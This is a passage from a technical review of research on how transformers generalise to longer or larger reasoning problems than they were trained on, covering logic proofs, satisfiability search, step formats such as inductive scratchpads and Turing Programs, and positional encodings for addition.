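These were small models working on artificial problems, and each token was labelled as part of a fact, a premise, a conclusion or the question. Large language models do not get such labels, and general training does not teach them to solve these problems without written steps. Vompa and Tammet also tested open-weight models with about 30 billion parameters on problems up to depth 6. Without written steps, the models were at chance on label-priority problems from depth 2 onwards, but with a chain of thought Qwen3 30B stayed above 90%.

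### Names that never occurred in training

Larger problems can also need more names. Vompa and Tammet avoided this difficulty by drawing all their predicates from the same 150 tokens, so a problem with 60 predicates contained no new names. In *To See the Unseen*, Lazić, Fowl and colleagues (2026) trained ten-layer transformers to write forward-chaining proofs for problems with up to 20 predicates and 40 rules, and kept 100 tokens out of training to use as names in the test. The test problems were no larger than those in training, but a standard transformer failed even when only the predicate in the question had a new name.

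One cause is that the model learns never to write a token that is never correct in training. It left the new name out of its proofs or replaced it with a familiar one, so it usually missed proofs that existed. The other cause is that the model becomes almost unable to distinguish the new names from one another. These models use one vector per token, both to read the token and to write it. Training pushes the vectors of all unused tokens in much the same direction, and weight decay, a common setting that shrinks the weights slightly at each update, reduces the differences between them.

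Lazić and colleagues proved that under gradient descent each update multiplies the distance between two such vectors by at most

1 − ηλ + ηr²p,

where η is the learning rate, λ the strength of the weight decay, r a limit on the size of the network's final internal vector, and p the highest probability the model gives to either unused token. As the model learns not to write these tokens, p approaches zero, the factor falls below one and the vectors move together.

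The two causes had different remedies. Adding an attention component that copies tokens from the problem, and training on 9,600 different names, was enough when one name was new but not when all of them were, because the model could not tell the new names apart. Keeping the token vectors fixed at their random starting values solved that problem, as did resetting them every 100 steps, given enough different names in training or the copying component. But fixed vectors made models worse at ordinary language, so fixing them is not a good general solution.

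The effect also occurs in released models. Google's Gemma 3 models have 99 tokens reserved for later use. In the smallest model, the vectors for these tokens had an average cosine similarity of 0.78 (1 means the same direction), compared with 0.09 for ordinary tokens. Fine-tuning that model to 90% accuracy on logic problems took about 5,000 steps when the names were reserved tokens, but fewer than 500 when they were letters or adjectives.

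Building new names from familiar tokens avoids these causes, but the length of the names can also affect results. Models did well on new names of familiar lengths and worse on names just one token longer, which some models cut short. A test with more conditions should use names of the same kind and length as those in training, or its results will also reflect the change in names.

### Problems that require guessing

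Forward chaining never has to take back a conclusion, but many other logic problems require trial and error, and results on larger versions of these are less encouraging. Pan, Ganesh and colleagues (2024) studied satisfiability in *Can Transformers Reason Logically?* This is the problem of deciding whether a set of true-or-false variables can be given values that meet every constraint in a list. Each constraint names three variables and requires at least one of them to have the value stated for it, as in "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". A solver guesses a value, works out what follows, and goes back to try another value if it reaches a contradiction.

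The researchers trained transformers with 70 and 160 million parameters to write out this process. One set of models trained on problems with 6 to 10 variables and another on problems with 11 to 15. Within those ranges, the models answered more than 99% of problems correctly, even when the problems came from a different generator. Some tests used pairs of problems that differed in a single token and had opposite answers, so shortcuts based on simple counts would not work. But accuracy dropped sharply on problems with more variables than in training.

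New names cannot explain the drop, because Pan and colleagues shuffled the variable names in training so that the models saw all 20. But the problems grew in several ways at once. Each variable added just over four constraints and about 17 tokens, so going from 10 variables to 20 raised the number of constraints from about 43 to about 85. The search also became longer. For a network that the researchers built by hand, the longest solutions stayed within 8p × 2^(0.08p) tokens for p variables, or about 140 tokens for 10 variables and 485 for 20. The closest comparison in Vompa and Tammet's study is therefore the test in which both the number of predicates and the depth exceeded the training range. In that test, an eight-layer model with a chain of thought scored only 61% on label-priority problems.

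Pan and colleagues built a transformer by hand, with only seven layers, that solved every test problem from 4 to 20 variables. The failure at 20 variables therefore means that, as with parity, training failed to produce a solution that a transformer can represent. Pan and colleagues think the failure reflects a limit of the architecture, because their hand-built network needs more parameters as the number of variables rises, and small errors from softmax attention prevent any fixed set of its weights from working at every size. That limit does not explain a failure at 20 variables.

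## Propositional proofs in Lean: when writing out the proof helps and when it hurts

In the experiments on facts and rules, writing out the steps usually helped with deeper problems. But Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026), in *Boule or Baguette?*, found two families of logical statements on which models that wrote a proof before giving a verdict did worse than models that answered directly. On one of these families, about half of the written proofs never reached a verdict.

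### Proofs that record a search

The PITA dataset has over 23 million statements of propositional logic with proofs in Lean, a language whose software can check each step. A statement joins variables and the constants "true" and "false" with "and", "or" and "implies" (written →). It counts as true if it holds whatever values the variables take, and as false otherwise. The model has to decide whether each statement is true or false.

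Each proof is the record of a search. For the statement p → (q or p), with Lean's notation put into words, it might run as follows:

```
State 0   Prove: p → (q or p)
State 1   Assume p. Prove: q or p
State 2   Try the left side. Prove: q     (dead end: return to state 1)
State 3   Try the right side. Prove: p
State 4   p is already assumed. Verdict: true
```

If every option leads to a dead end, the verdict is false. Tong and colleagues kept the dead ends in the proofs because earlier research had found that models prove more theorems when they are also trained on failed attempts. Each state repeats the assumptions made so far, so the text grows quickly.

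### Four families of statements

The statements come in four families. A statement's size is its number of atoms, counting each appearance of a variable or constant as one atom. The last column gives the average number of tokens per statement in each family.

| Family | Form | Example | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| FULL | Any statement of up to 5 atoms | p → (p or q) | about 400 |
| IMPLY | Only "implies", up to 7 atoms | p → (q → p) | about 1,100 |
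| OR | Is p in a list of alternatives? | p → (q₁ or p or q₂) | about 9,000 |
| PHP | Pigeonhole problems | (a₁ or a₃) and b₃ → (a₂ and b₂) or (a₃ and b₃) | about 20,000 |

In the PHP example, a₁ means that pigeon A is in hole 1. The statement is that if A is in hole 1 or 3 and B is in hole 3, then they share hole 2 or hole 3. It is false because A could be in hole 1. Pigeonhole problems are a standard stress test for proof systems because their proofs can grow exponentially with the number of pigeons and holes.

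Tong and colleagues describe the families by depth and breadth, but use neither word in quite its usual sense. Depth is the number of distinct states in the proof after the starting one, which is four in the example above. This count includes dead ends, so a proof can be deep even if few of its steps depend on one another.

The paper's breadth is the number of distinct statements of a given size in a family, ignoring variable names and the order and grouping of terms joined by "and" or "or". "Variety" is a less confusing name, because breadth doesn't measure how many conditions a single problem states. For example, an OR statement may list many alternatives, but there are only two distinct OR statements of each size, one with p among the alternatives and one without. FULL and IMPLY are varied and fairly shallow, like the round loaf in the paper's title, while OR and PHP have little variety,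 like the long loaf, and PHP is the deepest of the four.

### Training on short proofs, testing on long ones

The researchers fine-tuned language models from the Qwen2.5-Coder, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 series. For each family, they trained on statements whose proofs were no longer than the median and tested on statements with longer proofs. One version of each model learned to write the whole search and then the verdict, and the other learned to give only the verdict. Both versions did well on new statements within the training range.

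In OR, longer proofs usually come from longer lists. FULL statements never exceed five atoms, so as their proofs get longer, the search grows much more than the number of conditions.

The table shows results for the largest Qwen models tested, which had 32 billion parameters (7 billion for PHP, because of the cost of training on such long proofs). The figures are average percentages of test statements. Giving no verdict within the 32,000-token limit counted as wrong.

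| Family | Direct answer: correct | Written proof: correct | Written proof: wrong verdict | Written proof: no verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FULL | 78.6 | 88.3 | 9.4 | 2.3 |
| IMPLY | 34.8 | 76.4 | 21.7 | 1.9 |
| OR | 100.0 | 96.6 | 0.4 | 3.0 |
| PHP | 83.4 | 36.6 | 14.0 | 49.4 |

Writing out the proof helped on the two varied families, FULL and IMPLY, and hurt on the other two. It lowered scores on PHP by an average of 47 points, and Tong and colleagues put the gap at up to 50. The Gemma and Llama models showed the same pattern. The benefit on FULL and IMPLY was clearest in larger models. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that wrote proofs scored 59% on IMPLY in a separate test, compared with the 32-billion-parameter average of 76%. Results also varied a lot between training runs, with a standard deviation for written proofs of 25 points on IMPLY and 20 on PHP.

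The large gap on IMPLY arises mostly because 99% of its training statements are true, but only 14% of its test statements are. The direct model had learned to answer "true" too readily and recognised only 27% of the false statements. Always answering "false" would have scored 86%, more than either version. When true and false statements get equal weight, the direct model scores 59% and the written-proof model between 67% and 70%, which shrinks the gap from 42 points to about 10. The written-proof score is a range because the records do not show which of the unfinished proofs were for true statements. With the same weighting, the direct model still leads on PHP, with 91% against at most 59%.

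The direct model may have succeeded on PHP partly by recognising problems from its training data. Tong and colleagues made all 51,000 PHP statements from 36 sampled problems by placing the brackets in every possible way. The placement affects the proof search but not whether the statement is true. If some versions of a problem had short proofs and others long ones, the same problem could appear in both training and testing, and a model that had memorised its answer could give it without any reasoning.

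### Proofs that never ended

On PHP, most of the written-proof model's errors were unfinished proofs. Out of 100 statements, it gave no verdict on 49 and a wrong verdict on 14, while the direct model gave a wrong verdict on about 17. The written-proof model was therefore wrong on more than a quarter of the 51 verdicts it gave. Counting only wrong verdicts out of all 100 statements would hide this and make writing a proof look slightly safer than answering directly. On OR, the written-proof model made few errors, and nearly all of them were unfinished proofs.

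One failed PHP proof matched the correct one for several thousand tokens, until the model numbered a state 100 instead of 59. It then diverged from the correct proof and never finished, although the correct proof fits easily within the limit. *Nested Depth Generalization in Transformers* describes a similar problem in nested logical expressions, where small errors spread through the written steps and lead to wrong answers.

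Long proofs offer more chances for such slips, and backtracking lets the model continue after one by returning to an earlier state and starting again. A direct answer carries neither risk. The token limit also contributes, because PHP examples average about 20,000 tokens and the test uses the longer half, which often leaves little room for extra steps.

### Correct verdicts from faulty proofs

Tong and colleagues scored only the verdict in the main experiment. To find out whether the proofs were sound, they took one 7-billion-parameter model from each family and ran its output on 100 longer statements through Lean. They checked whether Lean accepted every step, including those on abandoned branches, and whether the states the model wrote down matched Lean's.

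Of the correct verdicts, 16% on FULL, 61% on IMPLY, about 10% on OR and 38% on PHP followed a faulty proof. This test is strict because it counts errors on abandoned branches, which do not invalidate a proof that succeeds elsewhere. But Lean does not certify a verdict of "false", because it can confirm that each attempted step was legal but not that the model tried everything it needed to.

A verdict of "true" is easier to check, because the final proof either works or doesn't. All 32 of the model's "true" verdicts on OR came with a valid proof, as did 19 of 29 on FULL, 1 of 37 on IMPLY and none of 15 on PHP. Many of those IMPLY and PHP statements were probably false and so had no valid proof. The errors tended to come late. Lean accepted, on average, the first 82% of the steps in a PHP proof before reaching a bad one.

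If a model can reach a correct verdict without a correct proof, the benefit might come from training on proofs rather than from writing them at test time. Maltoni and Ferrara (2026) suggest something similar in *Deductive Logic in Language Models*. They found that for some kinds of deduction, a chain of thought acts more as a curriculum that helps the model learn harder patterns than as step-by-step guidance.

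Tong and colleagues tested this by taking two copies of a model already trained to write proofs and training one to answer directly and the other on more proofs, for a similar number of tokens. On FULL, the proof-writing copy had a median score of 82%, against 69% for the direct-answer copy. On IMPLY, the scores were 57% and 30%. On these families, then, having learned from proofs did not make direct answers as accurate as writing out the proof, at least when training on direct answers came afterwards. Vompa and Tammet, who did see direct answers improve, had trained on both kinds of answer together.

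On PHP, direct answers again did better, 48% to 2%, but the model had only half a billion parameters and results varied widely between runs.

A similar reversal appeared earlier in much smaller models. *Measuring Systematic Generalization in Neural Proof Generation with Transformers* (Gontier, Reddy and colleagues, 2020) trained transformers with about 3 million parameters on family stories, such as "Natasha is a granddaughter to Betty", and asked how two of the people were related. The training stories had two, four or six relations, and the test stories had up to ten. When the stories were simply worded, models that answered directly tended to do best. Models that wrote proofs seldom produced valid ones at lengths missing from training, including three and five relations.

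Gontier and colleagues then gave the models the correct proof and asked only for the answer. Accuracy improved, but the models still often failed to copy the answer from the proof when stories were longer than those in training. Long proofs can therefore lead to wrong answers even when they contain no errors.

### A simpler task with a theory

To study this problem in isolation, Tong and colleagues designed a task about chains of symbols, such as A → B → C → D. Given two symbols, the model must predict whether the first leads to the second. The prompt does not state the links, so the model has to learn them during training. Training covers pairs up to a certain distance apart, and the test uses pairs that are further apart. Adding chains increases the task's variety, and lengthening them increases its depth.

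The models had a single layer and no positional encoding. One version answered directly. The other first received a list of every symbol in the second symbol's chain, and it also learned to write that list. Longer distances did not lower the accuracy of the version with the list, however many chains there were, but the direct version's accuracy on distant pairs fell roughly with the square of the number of chains.

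The list helps because it turns unfamiliar questions into familiar ones. Suppose training includes A and B but not A and D. With the list, both questions contain the same symbols (A twice and B, C and D once each) in a different order. A model without positional encoding largely ignores order, so if it has learned to answer one question, it can answer the other.

The direct model has no such help. Its training data contains no distant pairs from the same chain, but it does pair each symbol with many symbols from other chains, where the answer is always "no". More chains mean more of these pairs, so the model becomes more likely to answer "no". Nearly all its errors on distant pairs were incorrect "no" answers.

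The list has a cost when chains are long. The trained models gave about equal attention to every symbol, so they worked from an average. The only sign of a "yes" is that the first symbol occurs twice, and in a list of L symbols this makes a difference of about one part in L. In an idealised version of the task, the argument limits accuracy to

1/2 + √H / (2√2 · L),

where H is the number of entries in each vector. Doubling the length of the list requires vectors four times as long to keep the same limit. This matches the experiments, in which the longest chains a model could learn grew with the square root of H when it used a list, but in proportion to H when it answered directly.

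The theory explains well why written steps help in varied tasks, but it explains the failures on PHP less well. It assumes that the list is already complete and correct, so it cannot explain proofs that never end. Its depth limit applies to what a model can learn in training, but the PITA models did well within the training range and failed only on longer proofs. The task is also easier than deduction, because every "no" pair comes from two different chains and the model never has to work out which symbol comes first. Results became much worse when the list stopped as soon as the first symbol turned up, so the benefit also depends on the format. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that the two tasks may involve different mechanisms.

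### Why deeper problems favoured written steps elsewhere

Vompa and Tammet found that models needed a chain of thought to do best on proofs deeper than those in training. This need not contradict the PITA results, because the two studies measure depth differently. Vompa and Tammet counted passes of forward chaining, each of which depends on the one before. A proof of an OR statement may take dozens of written states but requires little sequential reasoning, because a model answering directly only has to look for p in the list of alternatives, and attention can compare p with all of them at once.

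The written proofs also differ in length and structure. A forward-chaining proof for a problem with 60 predicates contains at most 60 conclusions. A PITA proof includes dead ends, returns to earlier states and repeated assumptions, and can run to thousands of tokens. The models that Pan and colleagues trained to write out a search with backtracking also failed on larger problems. Even in Vompa and Tammet's study, direct answers did better than chains of thought in one test on problems both larger and deeper than those in training, where the chains would have been longest.

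The studies also differed in their training data. Vompa and Tammet designed theirs to discourage shortcuts, whereas in PITA the balance of answers changed between training and test, and PHP offered few distinct problems. Tong and colleagues note that their comparison does not separate the effects of depth and variety from those of wording, token length or search procedure. The two sets of results are compatible if written steps help when the reasoning is truly sequential and the text stays manageable, but no experiment has yet varied these two factors independently on the same problems.

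The PITA models also had no opportunity to find a better way of writing proofs, because supervised fine-tuning trained them to reproduce a fixed search, including its dead ends. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for solutions that pass verification, could in principle favour shorter proofs or a different order of search, but Tong and colleagues did not use it. Changing the format might also help. When a model has to number its states and repeat a growing list of assumptions, it encounters unfamiliar text as soon as a proof exceeds the training range. Steps redesigned to look the same at every length can avoid this.

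## Step formats that stay the same at every length: the cycle task and its successors

Making steps look alike at every length is one remedy for the unfamiliar text in long PITA proofs. Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024) tested this in *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, using a task in which they could lengthen the reasoning without adding conditions.

### The cycle task

Each problem lists one-way links between nodes and asks whether a route leads from one node to another:

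```
Links:     a→c   b→f   c→e   d→b   e→a   f→d
Question:  Does a route lead from a to d?
```

Following the links from a gives c, then e, then a again, so the answer is no. The six nodes form two rings of three. In general, 2n nodes form either two rings of n nodes, with one of the two named nodes in each, or one ring of 2n nodes, with the named nodes on opposite sides. Each link is a condition, and a solver has to follow n links in either case.

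Abbe and colleagues chose rings because random graphs allow a shortcut. On random graphs with 24 nodes and 24 links, a simple rule scores about 82%: answer "no" if no link leaves the first node or none enters the second, and "yes" otherwise. A model that answered directly scored about 80% on the same graphs, and its answers closely matched the rule's. On ring graphs of the same size, the model answered "yes" every time, even when the route to check was only two links long.

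Every node in a ring has one link in and one link out, so counting links doesn't help a model find the answer. Any n − 1 links are equally likely to occur in the one-ring and two-ring versions, so a model has to combine at least n links before it has any information about the answer. A 10-million-parameter model that answered directly failed to learn the task within 100,000 training steps when n was 7 or more. Training on smaller rings as well made n = 7 learnable, but writing out the route worked much better because each step then requires finding only one link.

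### Why the ordinary chain of thought failed on longer routes

To test length generalisation, Abbe and colleagues kept every graph at 24 nodes and 24 links. In training, the model always had to follow six links. The graph was either a ring of six containing the first node and a separate ring of 18, or a single ring of 24 with the two nodes six links apart. In the test, the graph was either two rings of 12, or a single ring of 24 with the two nodes 12 links apart. The test therefore doubled the depth and the length of the written route, but kept the breadth and the length of the question the same.

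A model trained to write the whole route soon became perfect on the training graphs but failed on longer routes. The researchers concluded that it had overfitted to the number of steps. Every training route ended at the sixth link, so the rule "write six links, then answer" fits the training data just as well as "continue until you reach the target or return to the start".

The format also lets each step attend to all the earlier ones, so the text the model works from grows with the route. The model used learned absolute positions, and the later steps of a 12-link route fall at positions where it had never written anything in training. The experiment does not show how much each of these weaknesses contributed to the failure.

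### The inductive scratchpad

Abbe and colleagues' solution, the inductive scratchpad, divides the chain of thought into states and lets the model use only the question and the latest state. In the cycle task, a state is a single node:

```
Question + a   gives   c
Question + c   gives   e
Question + e   gives   a   (back at the start, so the answer is no)
```

After the model writes a state, the software deletes all the earlier ones or masks them from attention. It also renumbers the positions so that the latest state always comes directly after the question. The model then writes the next state, and this repeats until it writes an end marker. Its input has the same form after three links as after 300, and nothing in it indicates how many steps the model has taken.

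Training likewise splits each worked solution into one-step examples, with the question and one state as the input and the next state as the output, so the model learns a single operation that it can repeat. A relative positional encoding alone would not achieve this, because the distance between the question and the newest state would still grow with every step, and the older states would remain accessible.

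With this format, the model trained on six-link routes also solved the 12-link ones.

### Parity and addition

A longer parity problem also has a longer question, and the inductive scratchpad does nothing about unfamiliar positions there. Abbe and colleagues avoided these by scattering the bits at random over 60 slots and leaving the other slots blank, so that training covered every slot. Each state records the slot of the next bit, its value and the parity so far. With eight slots numbered from 0, the input `_ 1 _ 0 1 _ _ 1` gives:

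```
slot 1, bit 1, parity odd
slot 3, bit 0, parity odd
slot 4, bit 1, parity even
slot 7, bit 1, parity odd
```

The researchers trained ten models on strings of up to 30 bits. The models typically generalised to about 50 bits, and some runs reached 55. The number of bits and steps grew, but the question always filled 60 slots, which also limited the length of the test strings.

For addition, they tried two formats. The first used blanks and slot numbers in the same way and extended from 10 digits to 18. The second removed the need to look for the right digits. It pads both numbers to a fixed length with random characters, then rotates them by one place at each step, so that the digits to add are always the last ones:

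```
kp$27 + wd$85
7kp$2 + 5wd$8    7 + 5 = 12, so write 2 and carry 1
27kp$ + 85wd$    2 + 8 + 1 = 11, so write 1 and carry 1
Both numbers now end in $, so write the carry: 112
```

Models trained on up to four digits in this format could add 26-digit numbers, and some runs reached 30 digits, the most the padding allowed. The extrapolation factor was 6.5, compared with 1.8 for the first format. Both formats hide earlier states, so the difference suggests that finding the right digits was the main limit on the first one. With the second format, however, someone has to rewrite each problem in an unnatural way before the model can solve it.

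### Copying the last step with small changes

Turing Programs, the method that Hou and colleagues proposed, also build each step from the one before. They take their name from the Turing machine, an abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one cell at a time, and can carry out any algorithm. The tape changes very little from one step to the next. A Turing Program writes out the tape after every step, so each line is a copy of the previous line with a few small edits. For addition, each line drops the last digit of both numbers and updates the carry and the result. In simplified form:

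```
27 + 85
2 + 8     carry 1, result 2
          carry 1, result 12
112
```

This works only if the model can copy long text accurately. Hou and colleagues therefore used Hard-ALiBi, a positional encoding that earlier research had found works well for copying. It restricts some attention heads to the last few tokens and lets the others attend to everything, but without position information. The model also sees only the most recent 500 tokens. For 100-digit numbers, that is enough for only a few lines, so the oldest steps drop out of its input, much as in the inductive scratchpad.

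| Task | Largest size in training | Test size | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two numbers | 50 digits | 100 digits | 98% |
| Multiplying by a one-digit number | 50 digits | 100 digits | 97% |
| Multiplying by a three-digit number | 50 digits | 100 digits | 97% |
| Fitting a line to data by gradient descent | 50 data points | 80 data points | 95% |

Models trained to simulate randomly generated Turing machines also generalised from 50 input tokens to more than 100. The question itself got longer in these tests, unlike in Abbe and colleagues' experiments. Accuracy on longer addition problems still varied considerably between random seeds.

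Hou and colleagues proved that transformers can carry out Turing Programs for any Turing machine, so in principle the method covers any algorithm. The proof does not guarantee that training will find the right weights. The method also takes roughly 15,000 tokens for a 100-digit addition, because every line repeats most of the one before.

Writing each step as an edited copy is not always enough. Valle and Reid (2026), in *Protoreasoning in Tiny Transformers*, trained models with about a million parameters on strings of 32 nested bracket pairs. One task was to find the most deeply nested chain of brackets. Each step repeated the previous one with some brackets removed, until only the answer was left. Accuracy was above 95% when the test depths lay between depths that occurred in training.

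The models did much worse when trained on deeply nested strings and tested on shallow ones. Their accuracy was 22%, compared with 40% for models that answered directly. A shallow string has more brackets outside the answer, so its solution takes more steps. If each step removes one pair, a string nested 20 deep takes 12 steps and one nested 4 deep takes 28.

Unfamiliar positions are probably not the main cause, because Valle and Reid inserted random gaps in the position numbers during training. This format may have failed where the inductive scratchpad succeeded because the model could still attend to all its earlier steps, although the tasks also differ.

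### Which formats can extend to any length

*A Theory for Length Generalization in Learning to Reason* (Xiao and Liu, 2024) gives a general condition under which a step format can work at every length. It divides each step into finding the items to combine, combining them, and writing the result back into the text. A model can learn to combine the items if there are finitely many possible combinations and training includes all of them. Finding the items is harder, because they can be further apart in longer problems.

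Their condition uses R, the largest distance between items that a single step combines in a problem of any size. If R is finite, a window of 4R + 1 tokens is enough to determine whether the token in the middle belongs to the next step. A model that learns the right answer for every such window can find the next step in a text of any length.

Parity can be written in a format that meets this condition, by replacing the first two digits with their combined parity at each step:

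```
1 1 0 1
0 0 1
0 1
1
```

The two digits are always next to each other, so R is 1 and the window is five tokens long. Each place in the window can be 0, 1 or empty, so there are only 3⁵ = 243 windows to learn.

The format that Anil and colleagues used in their fine-tuning experiments does not meet this condition, because the bits stay in place and the model writes the running parities after them. With n bits, each step combines a bit and a parity that are n − 1 places apart, so R grows without limit as n increases. The surrounding tokens don't identify the next bit to process either, since in a long string of ones it has the same neighbours as the bit before it.

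A format can still work when R is infinite. Xiao and Liu's weaker condition, called (n, r)-consistency, lets a step combine distant items if n windows of r tokens each always identify them unambiguously. Addition in the style of a Turing Program meets this condition because the next digits to add are always the one just before the plus sign and the last one in the second number. Addition that leaves both numbers unchanged does not meet it, because halfway through a sum such as 11111 + 11111, the digits to add next look the same as those already added. Xiao and Liu designed formats for parity, addition and multiplication that meet the condition, and report that a standard transformer generalised perfectly with them.

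The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Cho and colleagues achieved near-perfect parity results without changing the written steps, by giving each bit and its step matching position numbers. The theorem assumes that training covers every possible window, which is realistic for a task with 243 windows but not for many others. For arithmetic with brackets, R is 4 and the window has 17 tokens. Ten digits, four operators and two brackets can form about 3 × 10²⁰ strings of that length. Many of these are not valid arithmetic, but no training set could include all the rest. Even with full coverage, the theorem shows only that a suitable function exists, not that gradient descent will find it.

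### What gradient descent provably learns

Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization*, do prove what gradient descent finds, though for a much simpler model with one layer and no positional encoding. The model has to track a state through a series of actions. One example is a dial with positions 0 to 5:

```
b is a turned by 3.   c is b turned by 4.   a is 2.
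So b is 5.   So c is 3.
```

The chain of thought gives the value of each variable in turn. Each step depends on the last value written and the action that applies to it. Adding actions adds conditions, steps and tokens.

How far the model can extend beyond its training range depends on the kind of action. On a dial, exactly one turn leads from any position to any other, so mathematicians call the action simply transitive. Shuffling five cups with a ball under one is not simply transitive, because many shuffles have the same effect on the ball. For example, 24 of the 120 possible shuffles move it from the first position to the third.

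Huang and colleagues proved that a model trained on short problems of the first kind can solve problems of length up to d^c, where d is the maximum length in their setting and c is a constant between 0 and 1. For shuffles, it can only solve problems up to a fixed multiple of the training length. In their experiments, models trained on a six-position dial remained almost perfect at much greater lengths, while those trained on shuffles of five items soon failed as the problems got longer.

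The difference comes from how sharply attention focuses on the two relevant statements. With dial-like actions, training concentrates almost all the attention on them. With shuffles, other statements keep some of the attention, and their share increases as the problem grows. A chain of thought can therefore have the right form at every length and still fail because the model does not retrieve the right items reliably enough.

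Training on the model's own solutions can extend the limit. The model solves problems twice as long as those it has trained on, then trains on its solutions, which prepares it for the next doubling. Huang and colleagues proved that this eventually reaches the maximum length d, and that the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of d. Going from 4 actions to 1,024 takes eight doublings. In their experiments, several rounds made the model about as good with shuffles as it was with the dial. Other researchers have applied the method to addition. It depends on the model's solutions being mostly right at each new length, since no one else supplies the answers.

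The result for shuffles also shows that training can find solutions that need written steps. If a widely accepted conjecture in complexity theory is true, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can track shuffles of five items at every length without writing out steps.

### Replacing old steps with a summary

The inductive scratchpad keeps only the latest state after each step. A less drastic approach lets the model write many steps, summarise them, delete the originals and continue from the summary. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (Brösamle and Eckstein, 2026) tested this on Sudoku.

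Small transformers were trained to imitate a backtracking solver that always turns next to the empty cell with the fewest candidate digits. After about 512 tokens, the model writes a summary of the original clues and the choices still in force, then continues from that summary alone.

Brösamle and Eckstein trained a model with 85 million parameters only on puzzles whose full solution traces took up to 4,096 tokens. It solved 99.96% of 10,000 randomly chosen test puzzles and 92 of the 100 hardest, which each required between 1 and 9 million tokens, at least 250 times the training maximum. When they lowered the training limit to 2,048 tokens, the model still solved 69 of the 100 hardest.

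Even the shortest of these hard puzzles takes more than 2,000 segments between summaries. If errors are independent and the model never recovers from them, a 92% success rate means it gets at most about one segment in 25,000 wrong. So backtracking itself was not an obstacle, although the models Pan and colleagues trained to search in a similar way failed on larger problems.

Models that kept the whole chain of thought did not extend in this way, and failed on puzzles that needed much more text than those in training. A six-layer model trained on traces of up to 16,384 tokens did poorly well before that limit, although a model of the same size worked well with summaries. Adding two layers solved the problem within the training range, while more precise arithmetic made almost no difference. This agrees with the researchers' theory, which bounds the model size needed for an ordinary chain of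 thought by the logarithm of the number of steps. With summaries, the bound depends on the logarithm of the memory the computation needs.

Brösamle and Eckstein call their result "constant-space generalization" and describe it as significantly simpler than length generalisation. Every puzzle has 81 cells, and the solver's current state takes up a similar amount of space in easy and hard puzzles. A puzzle that takes millions of tokens therefore has more segments than the training puzzles, but the segments are about the same length. The experiment did not test larger grids, which would need longer summaries because they have more cells.

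*Reasoning Cache* (Wu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar method to mathematics in ordinary language, where no solver defines what a summary must contain. A language model reasons about a problem, writes a summary of one or two paragraphs and discards the reasoning. In the next round, it works from the problem and the summary, and it can continue the earlier attempt, check it or start again. The method relies on the observation that models often solve a problem more easily with a summary of an earlier attempt than from scratch.

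The researchers used reinforcement learning to make a 4-billion-parameter model better at working from summaries. They saved summaries from earlier rounds and reused them as starting points, so training did not require very long solutions. The training budget was 16,000 tokens. On problems from HMMT, a mathematics competition for school students, accuracy rose from 40% with that budget to nearly 70% with about 500,000 tokens. On IMO-AnswerBench, a set of olympiad problems, it rose from 41% to 58% with 256,000 tokens. The model without this training also improved with the same procedure, but by less.

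These tests increased the amount of work on each problem but kept the problems the same. The results therefore show that a model can make good use of far more reasoning than it had in training, but not that it can handle more conditions. The summaries are also less dependable than those in the Sudoku experiment, which preserve everything the solver needs. A summary in ordinary language can omit a useful result or record a wrong one, so later rounds have to check it. In one example from Wu and colleagues, the summary proposed a set of numbers as the solution, and the next round began by checking that solution.

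## Addition with more digits and more numbers: the role of position information

Researchers have made more progress on addition than on almost any other test of length generalisation. In 2023, models could barely add numbers longer than those they had trained on. A year later, models trained on numbers of up to 30 digits could add 200-digit numbers, and models trained to add up to ten numbers could add thirty. Most of the improvement came from helping the model find the digits it has to add.

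A sum can grow by having longer numbers or more numbers. Making two numbers longer adds columns but not conditions. Each extra number adds a condition, and a model that keeps a running total also has to write another total.

### Why the digits fall out of line

Two digits and a carry can combine in only 200 ways, so the hard part, as Xiao and Liu's theory suggests, is finding the right digits. Suppose both numbers have n digits, and the ones digit comes first in both numbers and in the answer. Each time the model writes an answer digit, the two digits it needs are n and 2n + 1 tokens back. These distances are 10 and 21 tokens for 10-digit numbers, and 11 and 23 for 11-digit numbers. A model trained on up to 10 digits has never had to look back 23 tokens, and the distances that worked for 10-digit numbers now lead to the wrong columns.

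Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, found that on 11-digit sums, models trained on up to 10 digits often added digits adjacent to the ones they should have added. Writing each pair of digits side by side did not help, because the models then put the results in places next to the correct ones. Errors were about equally common with and without a carry, so carrying was not the main difficulty.

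### Positional encodings compared

Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023) made an early systematic comparison of positional encodings in *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers*. They trained models with 107 million parameters on ten tasks, including addition, sorting and parity. For most tasks, training problems had up to 20 items and test problems up to 40.

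| Encoding | How it supplies word order | Results on longer problems |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute | Adds a fixed pattern of sine and cosine values for each position | Poor |
| Rotary | Rotates vectors so that scores depend on distance | Poor |
| ALiBi | Subtracts a penalty that grows with distance | Middling |
| T5 relative bias | Adds a learned number for each distance, with one shared number for all long distances | Best of the four |
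| None | Supplies nothing | As good as T5's or better |

A model with no position encoding can still compute positions, because each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. If the token at position t attends equally to all t tokens so far, and only the start marker has the value 1, it receives 1/t, which later layers can turn into a position. The gap between neighbouring values shrinks with length, however, from about 0.009 between positions 10 and 11 to only 0.0001 between positions 100 and 101. The method also needs more than one layer. A single-layer model with no position encoding gives the same first answer digit however the digits of the question are rearranged.

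These models ranked first but still generalised poorly. On addition, Zhou and colleagues put the extrapolation factor in Kazemnejad's study at only 1.125. *Length Generalization of Causal Transformers without Position Encoding* (2024) calls the generalisation Kazemnejad and colleagues found "extremely weak", though slightly better than with explicit encodings. The comparison also disadvantaged absolute encoding, because the higher positions never occurred in training. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) reports that absolute encoding did better than no encoding when training covered every position.

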